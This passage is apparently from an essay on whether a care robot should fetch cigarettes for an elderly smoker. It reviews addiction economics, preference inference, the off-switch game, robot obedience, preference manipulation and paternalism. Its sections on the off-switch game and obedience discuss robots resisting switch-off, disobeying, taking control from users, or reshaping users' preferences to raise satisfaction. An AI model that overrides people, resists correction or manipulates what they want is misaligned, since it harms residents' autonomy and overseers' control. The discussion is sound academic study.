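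Surveys of regret give a much more lopsided result. In late 2002, Fong, Hammond and colleagues telephoned more than 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. About 90% agreed that they would not have started smoking if they had their time again (*The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries*, 2004). In later American rounds of the same project, up to 2011, between 88% and 90% agreed, and in a 2012 Gallup poll 88% of smokers wished they had never started.

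The question was about starting to smoke, so the answers don't show that nearly every smoker is an unwilling addict. Someone of Mohammed's age may have started sixty years ago, and he can regret that and still not want to quit now. Suppose, for illustration, that the 90% who regret starting and the 60% of older smokers who want to quit described the same group. At least 30% of that group would then regret starting but not want to quit. The 30% is not an estimate, because the two figures come from different years and different samples, but it shows that nearly all smokers could regret starting while many of them still don't want to quit.

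Millions of smokers want to quit but don't succeed, which can also be interpreted in two ways. If we trust what they say, they are unable to do what they want, but if we judge only by their behavior, most of them may prefer smoking to the discomfort of stopping. Economists have developed both interpretations in some detail.

### Rational addiction and present bias

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, treated addiction as something that a person with stable preferences might choose. In their model, as Gruber and Köszegi (2001) explain in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, a good is addictive if it produces both reinforcement and tolerance. Reinforcement means that the more someone has smoked, the more he wants to smoke. Tolerance means that the more he has smoked, the less well off a given amount of future smoking will leave him. The rational addict knows all this, and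 he smokes only if the pleasure outweighs the price of the packet and the harm of becoming more addicted together.

In the model, past smoking makes present smoking more enjoyable, so a person who expects higher prices to make them smoke less next year has a reason to start cutting down now. Economists can test this, and earlier studies did find that next year's price predicted this year's cigarette sales. Gruber and Köszegi doubted that this showed foresight. Of 160 changes in US state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, legislatures passed only eight at least a year in advance, so smokers could hardly have known about the rest that early.

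They therefore looked at the shorter period between the passing of a tax increase and the date it took effect. They measured smoking from birth records, which note whether each mother smokes and how much, and which provided about four million observations a year. Smoking fell after a state announced an increase but before anybody had to pay it, so these smokers were looking ahead. They were women who had just had a baby, and their situation is very different from that of an elderly man with bad lungs, but the result counts against the idea that addicts think only about today.

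A smoker can look ahead and still fail to keep to a plan. Becker and Murphy assumed that a person will still want next week what he now wants for next week. Gruber and Köszegi thought this fitted badly with the many smokers who say they want to quit but fail to, and with those who look for ways to control themselves. Their model kept the addictive good and the foresight but added present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now. Like Becker and Murphy's model, it predicts that smokers respond to future prices, and the two models' predictions were so close that the data could not distinguish between them.

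The two models still imply very different policies. If smokers are rational addicts, the state should tax cigarettes only for the harm that smoking does to other people. If they have present bias, the tax should also reflect the harm they do to themselves against their own longer-term wishes. Gruber and Köszegi put that harm at around $30 a packet, about 100 times the estimated harm to others, and calculated that the best tax was at least a dollar higher than it would be for rational addicts. A robot's designer faces much the same choice. A rational addict who asks for his cigarettes has already considered the damage to his health, whereas someone with present bias may be about to smoke a cigarette that he would have decided against yesterday.

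An example with invented numbers shows how alike smokers with and without present bias can look. George and Walter are residents who each get pleasure worth 5 from a cigarette. The later harm to George is 8, but he has present bias, so he gives anything that happens later only half the weight of what happens now. The later harm to Walter is 4, perhaps because he minds breathlessness less, and he has no present bias.

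| | George | Walter |
|---|---|---|
| Today's cigarette, judged today | 5 − (½ × 8) = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Tomorrow's cigarette, judged today | (½ × 5) − (½ × 8) = −1.5 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Tomorrow's cigarette, judged tomorrow | 5 − (½ × 8) = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

George and Walter both ask for a cigarette today, and it is worth exactly 1 to each of them. A robot could watch them smoke every afternoon for a year without learning how they differ. It would learn something if it asked each of them today whether he wants a cigarette tomorrow. Walter says yes. George says no, because he judges tomorrow's pleasure and tomorrow's harm from the same distance, and the harm outweighs the pleasure. When tomorrow arrives, George asks for a cigarette anyway, although his answer the day before was sincere.

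The example also helps distinguish present bias in old people from indifference to the distant future, which is easy to mistake for it. A man of 88 may care little about damage that takes ten years to appear, since he doesn't expect to live that long. This reduces his concern about the harm from today's cigarette and from tomorrow's by almost the same amount, so he is more like Walter than like George. His indifference may be sensible, and it would be a mistake for a designer to assume that every old man who discounts the future has a self-control problem.

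### Paying in advance to quit

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account in which to deposit money for six months. At the end, each saver took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Savers got their money back if they passed; otherwise, it went to charity. George has a use for such an account, but a rational addict has no obvious use for one because he can simply stop when he wants to.

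We can use George's numbers to estimate how much he would need to deposit. Suppose that one cigarette tomorrow is enough to make him fail. Tomorrow it will be worth 1 to him. If he lost the deposit immediately, any amount above 1 would stop him. But he loses it only at the end of the six months, so present bias halves the penalty too, and he needs a deposit of more than 2. Someone who overlooked this might set the deposit at 1.5, and George would smoke and lose his money.

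Of the smokers randomly chosen to receive the offer, 11% accepted it. The whole group that received the offer, including those who declined, was 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months, and the difference remained in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer made no difference to those who declined it, the whole effect came from the 11% who accepted, and their chance of passing rose by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11). Giné and colleagues disclose that two of the three researchers had ties to stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online.

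The people who signed up put money on quitting, which is stronger evidence of an endorsed preference than telling an interviewer they would like to quit, and about as good as such evidence gets outside a long conversation. The 89% who declined are harder to interpret. Some were presumably Walters. Others may have had no money to spare, expected to fail, or believed they could manage without help. Gruber and Köszegi think that smokers often underestimate how difficult quitting will be, and a George who makes that mistake would see no reason to pay for a deposit account. Declining the account is therefore weak evidence that someone is a settled smoker.

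### Whether there is a true preference to recover

When someone's choices vary with things that seem irrelevant, behavioural economists often treat some of those choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. Infante and colleagues call this method preference purification, after a phrase of Hausman's. By this reasoning, George's advance choice is his true preference and this afternoon's request is a mistake. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call decisions bad if people would not have made them with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

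Infante and colleagues object that this assumes everyone has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which ordinary psychology distorts before the person acts. They know of no psychological evidence for such an agent. They also argue that removing a person's errors might not uncover a preference. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he knows everything relevant, never miscalculates and has perfect self-control. SuperReasoner knows precisely how much he would enjoy the cake and what the fruit would do for his health, but he may still be unable to say which is worth more, because there may be no correct rate for trading pleasure against health. If there isn't, he makes no error of reasoning when he too takes whichever is displayed more prominently.

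The undecided resident could be in this position. He might know everything about what smoking does to his lungs and how much he enjoys it, and still find that neither outweighs the other. Perhaps he smokes when the garden is sunny and his friends are out there, and doesn't bother otherwise. If so, he does not yet have a settled preference about smoking for the robot to discover.

The critique also raises a problem for relying on choices made in advance. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack when they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier. Even though they were choosing in advance, their choices still depended on how they felt at the time. George might decline tomorrow's cigarette just after he has smoked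 one and accept it an hour later when he is craving the next. We could decide to trust the answer he gives when he is calm, but that would be our judgment, and the snack experiment doesn't show that it is right.

Infante and colleagues concede that it is "perhaps reasonable" to model two competing systems in drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, or who have quit and consciously avoid anything that might tempt them back. The resident who wants to stop smoking fits this description well if he has tried before. He has told people he wants to quit and has tried to, and he regards his lapses as failures. We can call this afternoon's cigarette a mistake by his own standards without assuming there is a perfectly rational agent inside him. The critique is weakest for the unwilling addict and strongest for the undecided resident, so I think a designer should treat the two differently.

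Hausman disputed the critique, partly by questioning whether purified preferences lack a basis in psychology. In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) offers a way to keep purification without the inner agent. He separates procedural rationality (roughly, how a person reasons) from structural rationality (roughly, whether a person's attitudes fit together). On the structural view, we can notice that George's attitudes clash and ask what he would prefer if they didn't, without supposing that anyone inside him is reasoning perfectly.

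I think this answers the complaint about psychology well, but it leaves a gap. A resident who intends to quit, believes that one cigarette will undo a month of effort and wants the cigarette anyway has conflicting attitudes. He could resolve the conflict either by leaving the cigarette alone or by giving up the resolution. Coherence alone gives no reason to choose one over the other, so the reason has to come from something else, such as how long he has held the resolution or how much he has already put into it.

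Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice that they call regularisation. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier questionnaire. The doctor may tidy those answers into a consistent ranking to reach a decision, but she should not claim that the patient held that ranking all along. Somebody acting for the resident who lacks capacity would be in much the same position, with a few remembered remarks about smoking that do not all agree.

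*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a compatible view of machine design. It holds that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is useful evidence about those things but should not itself be the target. This suggests that a robot might learn more by asking the undecided resident what he likes about going out to smoke than by asking whether he would rather have the cigarette or the gum, since that choice may change within hours. If he says he likes the company, he may want help getting to the garden more than he wants the cigarette.

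## Inferring what a resident wants, and deciding when to obey

Paster and colleagues give no probabilities for their robot's conclusion that Mohammed wants to smoke. Machine-learning researchers have studied this kind of inference for more than twenty years, mostly in small simulated worlds. A care robot in 2026 can also ask him in ordinary speech, but it still has to decide how strongly his answers and actions indicate what he wants, and whether to obey him while it is unsure.

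### Learning from what a person does

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine learns how to behave. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour, and a common version has five steps.

1. The designer lists the reward functions that the person might have and gives each one a starting probability, called a prior.
2. The designer specifies how likely a person with each reward function would be to make each choice.
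3. The robot observes a choice and multiplies each prior by the probability of that choice.
4. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which gives the updated probabilities.
5. It takes the action with the highest expected reward for the person.

Many researchers, including Fisac and colleagues, assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. In their model, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the option's value to them and β measures how reliably they pick the best one. Suppose a cigarette is worth 2 to Mohammed and gum is worth 1. With β at 0 he picks at random, with β at 1 he takes the cigarette 73% of the time, and with β at 5 he takes it more than 99% of the time. The model treats mistakes as random and makes them rarer when the options differ more in value.

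We can apply this method to the bag with invented numbers. The robot starts with a probability of 0.4 that gum would satisfy Mohammed, 0.3 that he wants cigarettes and 0.3 that he wants his phone, which Paster and colleagues admit could be in the bag. The probability that he insists on the bag is 0.1 if gum would satisfy him and 0.9 if he wants something inside it.

| What would satisfy him | Prior | Chance that he insists | Product | Updated probability |
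|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gum | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Cigarettes | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| His phone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

His insistence almost rules out the gum, but it raises the probability that he wants cigarettes only to about 0.47, because he would insist just as readily for his phone. If he insisted again, with the same chances of insisting for each item, the probability would rise to 0.496, and it could never pass 0.5 however often he insisted. Paster and colleagues' robot reaches a more certain conclusion because the phone is not on its list. Without the phone, the same insistence gives cigarettes a probability of 0.87.

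The robot would learn more by offering to bring only the phone. Suppose the resident would refuse with probability 0.9 if he wanted cigarettes or gum, and 0.1 if he wanted the phone. If he refuses, the probability that he wants cigarettes rises to 0.79.

What people ask for also depends on what they believe the robot can do. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) describe a user who asks for tea and gets a cup made from the low-quality leaves nearest the robot, although he was hoping for the good ones. They argue that asking him whether that is all he wants would fail, because people don't mention things they can't imagine the robot getting wrong. Mohammed may ask for the whole bag only because he doubts that the robot could find a phone inside it. If so, asking for the bag by name is no evidence that he wants cigarettes.

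### One reward function for two players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in having a robot watch people and adopt the reward function it infers. A robot that watched someone in the morning might adopt the goal of having coffee itself, when its goal should be for her to have coffee. Watching someone make coffee efficiently is also a poor way to learn, since she doesn't stop to show the robot where she keeps the spare packet.

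They proposed instead the two-player game that Fisac and colleagues' soup example is based on. The human and the robot are both scored by the human's reward function, which only she knows. The robot starts with a prior over what that function might be, so both players gain when it learns what she wants, and she has a reason to teach it.

An example with office supplies shows why teaching a robot one's preferences can differ from doing what one likes best. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, but the robot would infer a strong liking for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

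Fisac and colleagues later tested the idea on their simulated cooks, this time with four possible recipes. When the human made few slips (β = 5), the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time if each took account of the other's reasoning, compared with 46% under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. When she slipped often (β = 1) and her choices were close to random, the rates were 29% and 24%, so reasoning about each other helped much less.

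The human and the robot in this game can never want different things, because the game is defined to give them the same reward function. If Mohammed asks for cigarettes when the robot estimates that he cares more about his lungs, the robot can only conclude that it doesn't know what he wants or that he made a mistake. If the designer's prior includes only reward functions that put health first, it implicitly assumes that Mohammed shares the robot's health goal. The robot must then treat every request for a cigarette as his mistake.

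*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the related objection that the cooperative game replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. It adds that users who could observe their own reward function, as the game assumes, could simply tell the machine what it was. The undecided resident could not do this, because he has not settled how much smoking matters to him.

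In the cooperative game, Mohammed's behaviour is good evidence of what he wants because he gains by informing the robot. Paster and colleagues' robot falls outside this game because it keeps its health goal whatever he wants, and a resident who expects a veto may gain by misleading it. Once Mohammed notices that insisting on the bag leads to a refusal, he has a reason to say that he wants his phone.

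### What behaviour cannot show

Even if the robot knew that he meant to smoke, it would not know whether he endorsed smoking. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) address this gap in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

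A man who smokes every afternoon might therefore fit any of these descriptions.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To smoke, despite the harm | He picks what is best by his own standards |
| To stop smoking | He gives in to whatever is close at hand |
| Nothing in particular | He follows a fixed routine |
| The opposite of everything he does | He always picks the worst option |

Each description predicts the same smoking behavior. Watching him for longer or using a more capable machine would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what he would do in every possible situation.

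When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and found that preferring the simplest description doesn't help identify what a person wants. The absurd descriptions are among the shortest, and any sensible description has an opposite of about the same length, with both the wants and the way of choosing reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include all the details of human bias.

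People can still judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about how human beings go wrong, called normative assumptions, and that a robot would need some too. These assumptions leave one sensible explanation when a resident asks for water, but at least two when he asks for a cigarette, because he may be a settled smoker or he may want to stop. Their result therefore matters more for cigarettes than for most things a robot might fetch.

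### Evidence that separates wants from lapses

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried building some of those assumptions into the inference. One example is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. If an algorithm treats lapses as random, it will probably infer that he likes smoking, because he does it so regularly.

Their simulated people can have false beliefs and can give too much weight to the present. A reward that is d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. Some of these people are naive and don't foresee that they will change their minds. A naive person who prefers a vegetarian café sets off by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Others are sophisticated and foresee the change, so they take a longer route that avoids the shop.

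Evans and colleagues then inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after taking the longer route there. Under a model without present bias, the person appeared to prefer doughnuts. Under theirs, the probability that the person preferred the café was 0.59. They also asked 50 people which the person preferred, and 54% chose the café, give or take 7 points. That range includes an even split, so the result only weakly supports the model, but it does show that many people don't simply count visits.

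A resident might similarly leave through the side door to avoid the smokers' bench, or ask his daughter to keep his cigarettes at her house. But a robot could misread such behaviour. In Evans and colleagues' example, the longer route also passes a noodle shop that is closed, so the person may have been heading there, not knowing it was closed. Likewise, the resident may use the side door because he likes the roses there.

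The robot can also ask the resident about tomorrow's cigarette. George and Walter answered that question differently, although their requests today did not distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that what people report about their own values can change with something as slight as the order of the questions. If a resident gives the same answer on several calm mornings and has done something to act on it, that would be much better evidence than one answer given during a craving.

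*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer the reward function of someone still learning how to get what they want. It proves guarantees for some methods and settings, and shows that in others no guarantee is possible. A resident who moved in last month may be trying the gum, the garden and the day room to see what relaxes him. It would make sense for the robot to draw only cautious conclusions from those first weeks.

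### Why an uncertain robot should defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is designed to achieve the best outcome for the human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

Suppose Mohammed's robot is considering putting his cigarettes away in a cupboard. It estimates a 0.7 chance that he would be glad, an outcome worth 2, and a 0.3 chance that he would hate it, an outcome worth −4. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot tells him its plan first and he always answers in line with his own preferences, it will act only when he would be glad, so waiting for his answer is worth 1.4 on average.

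If he answers wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 1.4 − 2.6e, which is still better than acting at once unless he is wrong more than 46% of the time. A more confident robot has less reason to wait for his answer. If it becomes 95% sure that he would be glad, acting at once is worth 1.7, and waiting is better only if he is wrong less than about 10% of the time.

For a robot whose estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the advantage of waiting as σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C). E[π′] measures how sharply the human's willingness to let the robot act rises with the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot has more reason to wait when it is unsure and she chooses well, and less when its estimate is far from zero. Designers can't just make the robot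 as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use to her.

They illustrate the limits of deference with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. A designer might put Mohammed, an old man who craves cigarettes, in the same category. Mathematically, both are people who choose badly, but the toddler can't understand what is wrong with the car, while Mohammed may understand everything about cigarettes and value them more than the designer expected.

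Researchers have since changed some of the game's assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human is not fully rational, only an uncertain robot will leave its off switch alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when each side knows something the other doesn't, waiting may not be the robot's best policy even if the human is perfectly rational.

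### When the robot's model is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) considered a human who gives a series of orders to a robot that tries to infer what she really wants. They measured how much better or worse off she was with this robot, which sometimes disobeyed, than with one that always obeyed.

They proved that the best possible robot of this kind, if its model is correct, never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and does better whenever the human is not perfectly rational. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from the robot, although it also takes longer to learn from her. In the long run, it follows her orders only when they are best by her own standards.

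Disobeying can hurt the resident when the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose model lacked some of the relevant features obeyed too rarely, and could leave the human worse off than if it had always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to, but still learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers include too many features rather than too few, and err on the side of obedience for now.

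A designer of care robots could easily leave out features that matter to a resident. Suppose the robot's model of Mohammed includes his breathing, mood and sleep, but not the friends he smokes with or his wish to decide for himself. His requests will then look like poor ways to pursue the goals in the model. The robot will mistake the effect of the missing features for irrationality and refuse more of his requests.

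Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a robot's model of a person's preferences is missing a feature that matters. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and records which ones it would have disobeyed if each had been the first it ever received. A robot using the inference method they recommend should almost always obey a first order, because some set of preferences would usually explain it. If it would have disobeyed many of them, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should carry on obeying. In a care home, this would mean fetching whatever residents ask for while staff review what the robot would have refused. That may be acceptable for biscuits, but not for a lighter in a room with an oxygen supply. The test also wouldn't detect whether the robot had misjudged if a resident endorses his own desire for a cigarette, since it could make that mistake even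 with every relevant feature in its model.

These results concern simulated humans who make random errors and whose orders don't depend on one another. Armstrong and Mindermann draw a more worrying conclusion from the same argument. If a robot serves an irrational person better by sometimes disobeying him, it might serve him better still by taking control away from him. They note that their mathematics doesn't represent self-determination. Neither does Milli and colleagues' measure, which counts only how good the outcomes are.

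### Fetching, refusing or asking

Suppose now that the robot knows Mohammed wants a cigarette, and let p be the probability that he endorses smoking. The numbers below are invented.

| | He endorses smoking | He does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the cigarettes | 4 | −6 |
| Refuse | −5 | 3 |
| Ask, then do what suits the answer | 3 | 2 |

Asking costs 1, because it delays him and may annoy him, and for the moment we assume that he answers truthfully. The robot then fetches if he endorses smoking (4 − 1 = 3) and refuses if he doesn't (3 − 1 = 2). The expected values are:

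- fetching: 4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6
- refusing: −5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 8p
- asking: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Fetching is worth more than refusing when 10p − 6 is greater than 3 − 8p, or when p is above 0.5. Asking is worth more than refusing when p is above 1/9, and more than fetching when p is below 8/9, so the robot should ask when p is between those values. Even at p = 0.8, asking is worth 2.8, while fetching is worth 2.

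About 60% of older smokers in the American survey wanted to quit. If a designer used that as a rough guide and set p at 0.4, refusing would be worth −0.2, fetching −2 and asking 2.4. A robot that knew nothing about Mohammed except his age and that he smokes should therefore ask him.

Asking is less useful if the resident's answers are unreliable. If he gives the wrong answer one time in five, the robot should ask only when p is between about 0.31 and 0.69. If he always says yes because he is craving a cigarette and knows that yes will get him one, the question is useless then, although the robot could have asked him that morning. The burden of asking can also exceed 1. A settled smoker may tolerate the question once but resent it every afternoon, and if the burden reaches 4.5, asking is never the best choice.

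The recommendation also depends on who sets the numbers. Suppose the manager of a cautious care home fills in the table, and then a settled smoker does, with the penalty for asking kept at 1.

| | Fetch: endorses / does not | Refuse: endorses / does not | Fetching beats refusing above | Asking is best between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 4 / −6 | −5 / 3 | 0.50 | 0.11 and 0.89 |
| Care home manager | 1 / −10 | −1 / 3 | 0.87 | 0.50 and 0.92 |
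| Settled smoker | 4 / −2 | −8 / 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 and 0.67 |

At p = 0.4, the manager's robot refuses without asking, while the smoker's robot asks. At p = 0.7, the manager's robot asks, while the smoker's robot fetches the cigarettes straight away. Both robots have the same evidence about Mohammed and reason correctly from it. A doctor who thought only of Mohammed's lungs might enter −6 for fetching and 3 for refusing in both columns. Then p would make no difference, and the robot would have no reason to find out what Mohammed thinks.

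The −5 for refusing a man who endorses his smoking has to include both the pleasure he loses and whatever is wrong with overruling him. Nobody can infer from his behaviour how wrong it is to overrule him, so someone has to decide how much that counts.

### Robots that change what people want

So far p has been a fact about Mohammed that the robot tries to discover, but a robot that talks to him every day may change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice could then end up satisfied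 with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

In one model, a person's reward function can change from one step to the next, and the machine's actions can change it. For example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 points by his present standards, but once he has changed, he rates each repeat at +100. If the system adds up the points he gives at each step and plans for more than two steps, it gets the highest total by changing him.

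A care robot could shift a resident's preferences toward smoking or away from it. It could tell a resident who is trying to quit that one cigarette hardly matters at his age, or it could praise gum every afternoon until a resident who had chosen to keep smoking said he preferred gum. Both men might say they were satisfied.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. The last column below shows how their objections apply to a resident who has said he is quitting.

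| Rule | Whose judgement counts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His at each moment | The robot gains by making him easier to please |
| Final reward | His at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | His at the start | He can never change his mind |
| Natural shifts | His as it would have developed without the robot | The robot can't help him do better than that |
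| Constrained real-time reward | His at each moment, but the robot may not alter how his preferences develop | Even encouragement he wants may break the rule |
| Myopic reward | His at the next step only | The robot ignores later costs |
| Privileged reward | That of one "correct" set of preferences | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of him must find the robot's conduct at least as good as inaction | The robot may be able to do nothing |

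They found that every rule either could lead to influence the person would not want or was too cautious to be of much use. Their own proposal, unambiguous improvement, has a further problem for a robot that fetches things. It always allows the robot to do nothing, which here means leaving the cigarettes where they are. The rule would therefore favour refusal whenever the two sides of a resident disagreed, even though no one had argued that refusal was right.

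Recent work has looked for limits on influence instead of a single best rule. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) compares how a person's preferences develop with the machine and how they would under some baseline. It caps the total difference over time and the change at any one step. This could stop a robot from talking a resident out of his habits within a week. But someone has to choose the baseline, which might be a home without a robot or one where a nurse already urges everyone to give up such habits. Capping the size of the difference also restricts help a resident has asked for as much as uninvited pressure.

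The robot also has to decide which changes in a resident's wishes to follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a machine should adopt some changes, such as those that come from further thought, but may have reason to ignore others. To tell them apart, designers have to know why the person changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises personalised assistants that treat a user's current preferences as a fixed target. A robot would have this fault if it recorded "wants to quit" in March and still acted on it in December, or if it deleted the entry the first time the resident asked for a cigarette.

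### Protecting his options instead

Some researchers have the machine increase what a person can do instead of estimating the person's goals. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed assistance that increases human empowerment, meaning the person's ability to control their environment. They tested a simplified measure of empowerment in a user study where the system helped people steer a simulated craft. Such a robot might bring Mohammed his bag without knowing whether he wanted to smoke, use his phone or leave the bag closed, because having it would let him do any of these.

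*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant fills in the text it can predict with confidence and leaves the design decisions to the person. A care robot could likewise carry the bag, find his coat and open the garden door, but leave the decision about smoking to him.

However, a person may want fewer options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which tested its method only on simulated humans, raises this objection itself. A family with a child has fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that hinders people from having children. The resident who asks his daughter to keep his cigarettes at her house also gives up an option on purpose. A robot that tried to maximise his options would have a reason to bring the cigarettes back.

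The answer also depends on how far ahead the robot looks. The cigarettes give Mohammed more options this afternoon, but over several years smoking may leave him too breathless to walk to the garden, which removes many other options. Considering only a short period favours fetching the cigarettes and considering a long one favours refusing, so a designer who chooses the period is also taking a side in the disagreement about his health.

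*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defends a version of the approach on the grounds that people's goals change and nobody can identify them with certainty. Its version measures people's power to achieve a range of possible goals. The machine still needs a model of how people would behave if they had each goal, which is much the same as Armstrong and Mindermann's planner. This approach therefore works without knowing whether Mohammed wants to quit, but it requires an assumption about how well he would manage if he did.

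Giving Mohammed more options can leave other people with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that a machine that helps its user can reduce what bystanders can do, a problem that earlier studies of one person and one assistant mostly left out. If Mohammed smokes in the day room, a neighbour with asthma may have to leave. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* responds by combining the power of everyone affected and considering how fairly it is spread. The robot would then count both the neighbour's use of the day room and Mohammed's use of his bag, and the best choice might be to take the bag to him in the garden.

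## Is it paternalism for a robot to refuse?

If a robot won't bring Mohammed his bag even when he is alone in the garden, it is refusing for his own good. Philosophers usually discuss such refusals as a question of paternalism.

### Dworkin's three conditions

Gerald Dworkin's entry on paternalism in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing something, or by failing to do it, when:

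1. this interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. Y has not consented to it;
3. X does it only because X believes it will be good for Y.

Mohammed's case meets the second condition because he never agreed that the robot could refuse him. The resident who wants to stop smoking may have asked the robot last week to keep his cigarettes from him. If so, it is unclear whether that consent still holds when he asks for one this afternoon.

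A robot that refuses only because it is enforcing the smoking rule does not meet the third condition, although the managers may have acted paternalistically when they made the rule. The condition also mentions belief, which a robot may not have. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, avoid this difficulty with the term "robot-mediated paternalism". They judge a robot's conduct together with the human decisions that produced it, so the belief can belong to the designers. Their definition covers any action that involves a robot and aims to benefit a user who doesn't want the action or doesn't know its purpose, so it includes both open refusal and hidden influence, such as steering a smoker towards gum without telling him why.

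Only the first condition is in doubt, because a robot that leaves a bag where it is does not hold anybody down or lock a door. If refusing does interfere with Mohammed, the refusal is paternalistic, but it might still be right. Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, gives the example of parents who make their child wear a cycle helmet.

### Mill's bridge and the four residents

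John Stuart Mill opposed interfering with adults for their own good, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he wrote that anyone could seize a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and turn him back if there was no time to warn him. Mill thought this would not really infringe the man's liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river".

This is much like the case of the guide dog and the car. But Mill added that when harm is possible but not certain, the man himself must judge whether crossing the bridge is worth the risk. Others should warn him and then let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. Smoking is usually like this second case, because the harm is only a risk and there is plenty of time for a warning.

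In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg built a general theory on cases like the bridge. He accepted soft paternalism, which means intervening only when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary, but rejected hard paternalism, which also overrides informed, voluntary choices. He also allowed a temporary intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary, and thought the more serious and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. On this view, a robot could reasonably pause to ask any of the four residents whether he has thought about the risk.

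Dworkin also distinguishes between interfering with a person's means and interfering with his ends. A driver who cares more about safety than convenience may still not bother with a seat belt, and making him wear one interferes only with his means. But making a motorcyclist wear a helmet interferes with his ends if he prefers the wind in his hair to a lower risk of injury. The two distinctions give different results for different residents.

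| Resident | Soft or hard paternalism? | Means or ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Settled smoker | Hard, because he is informed and chooses freely | His ends |
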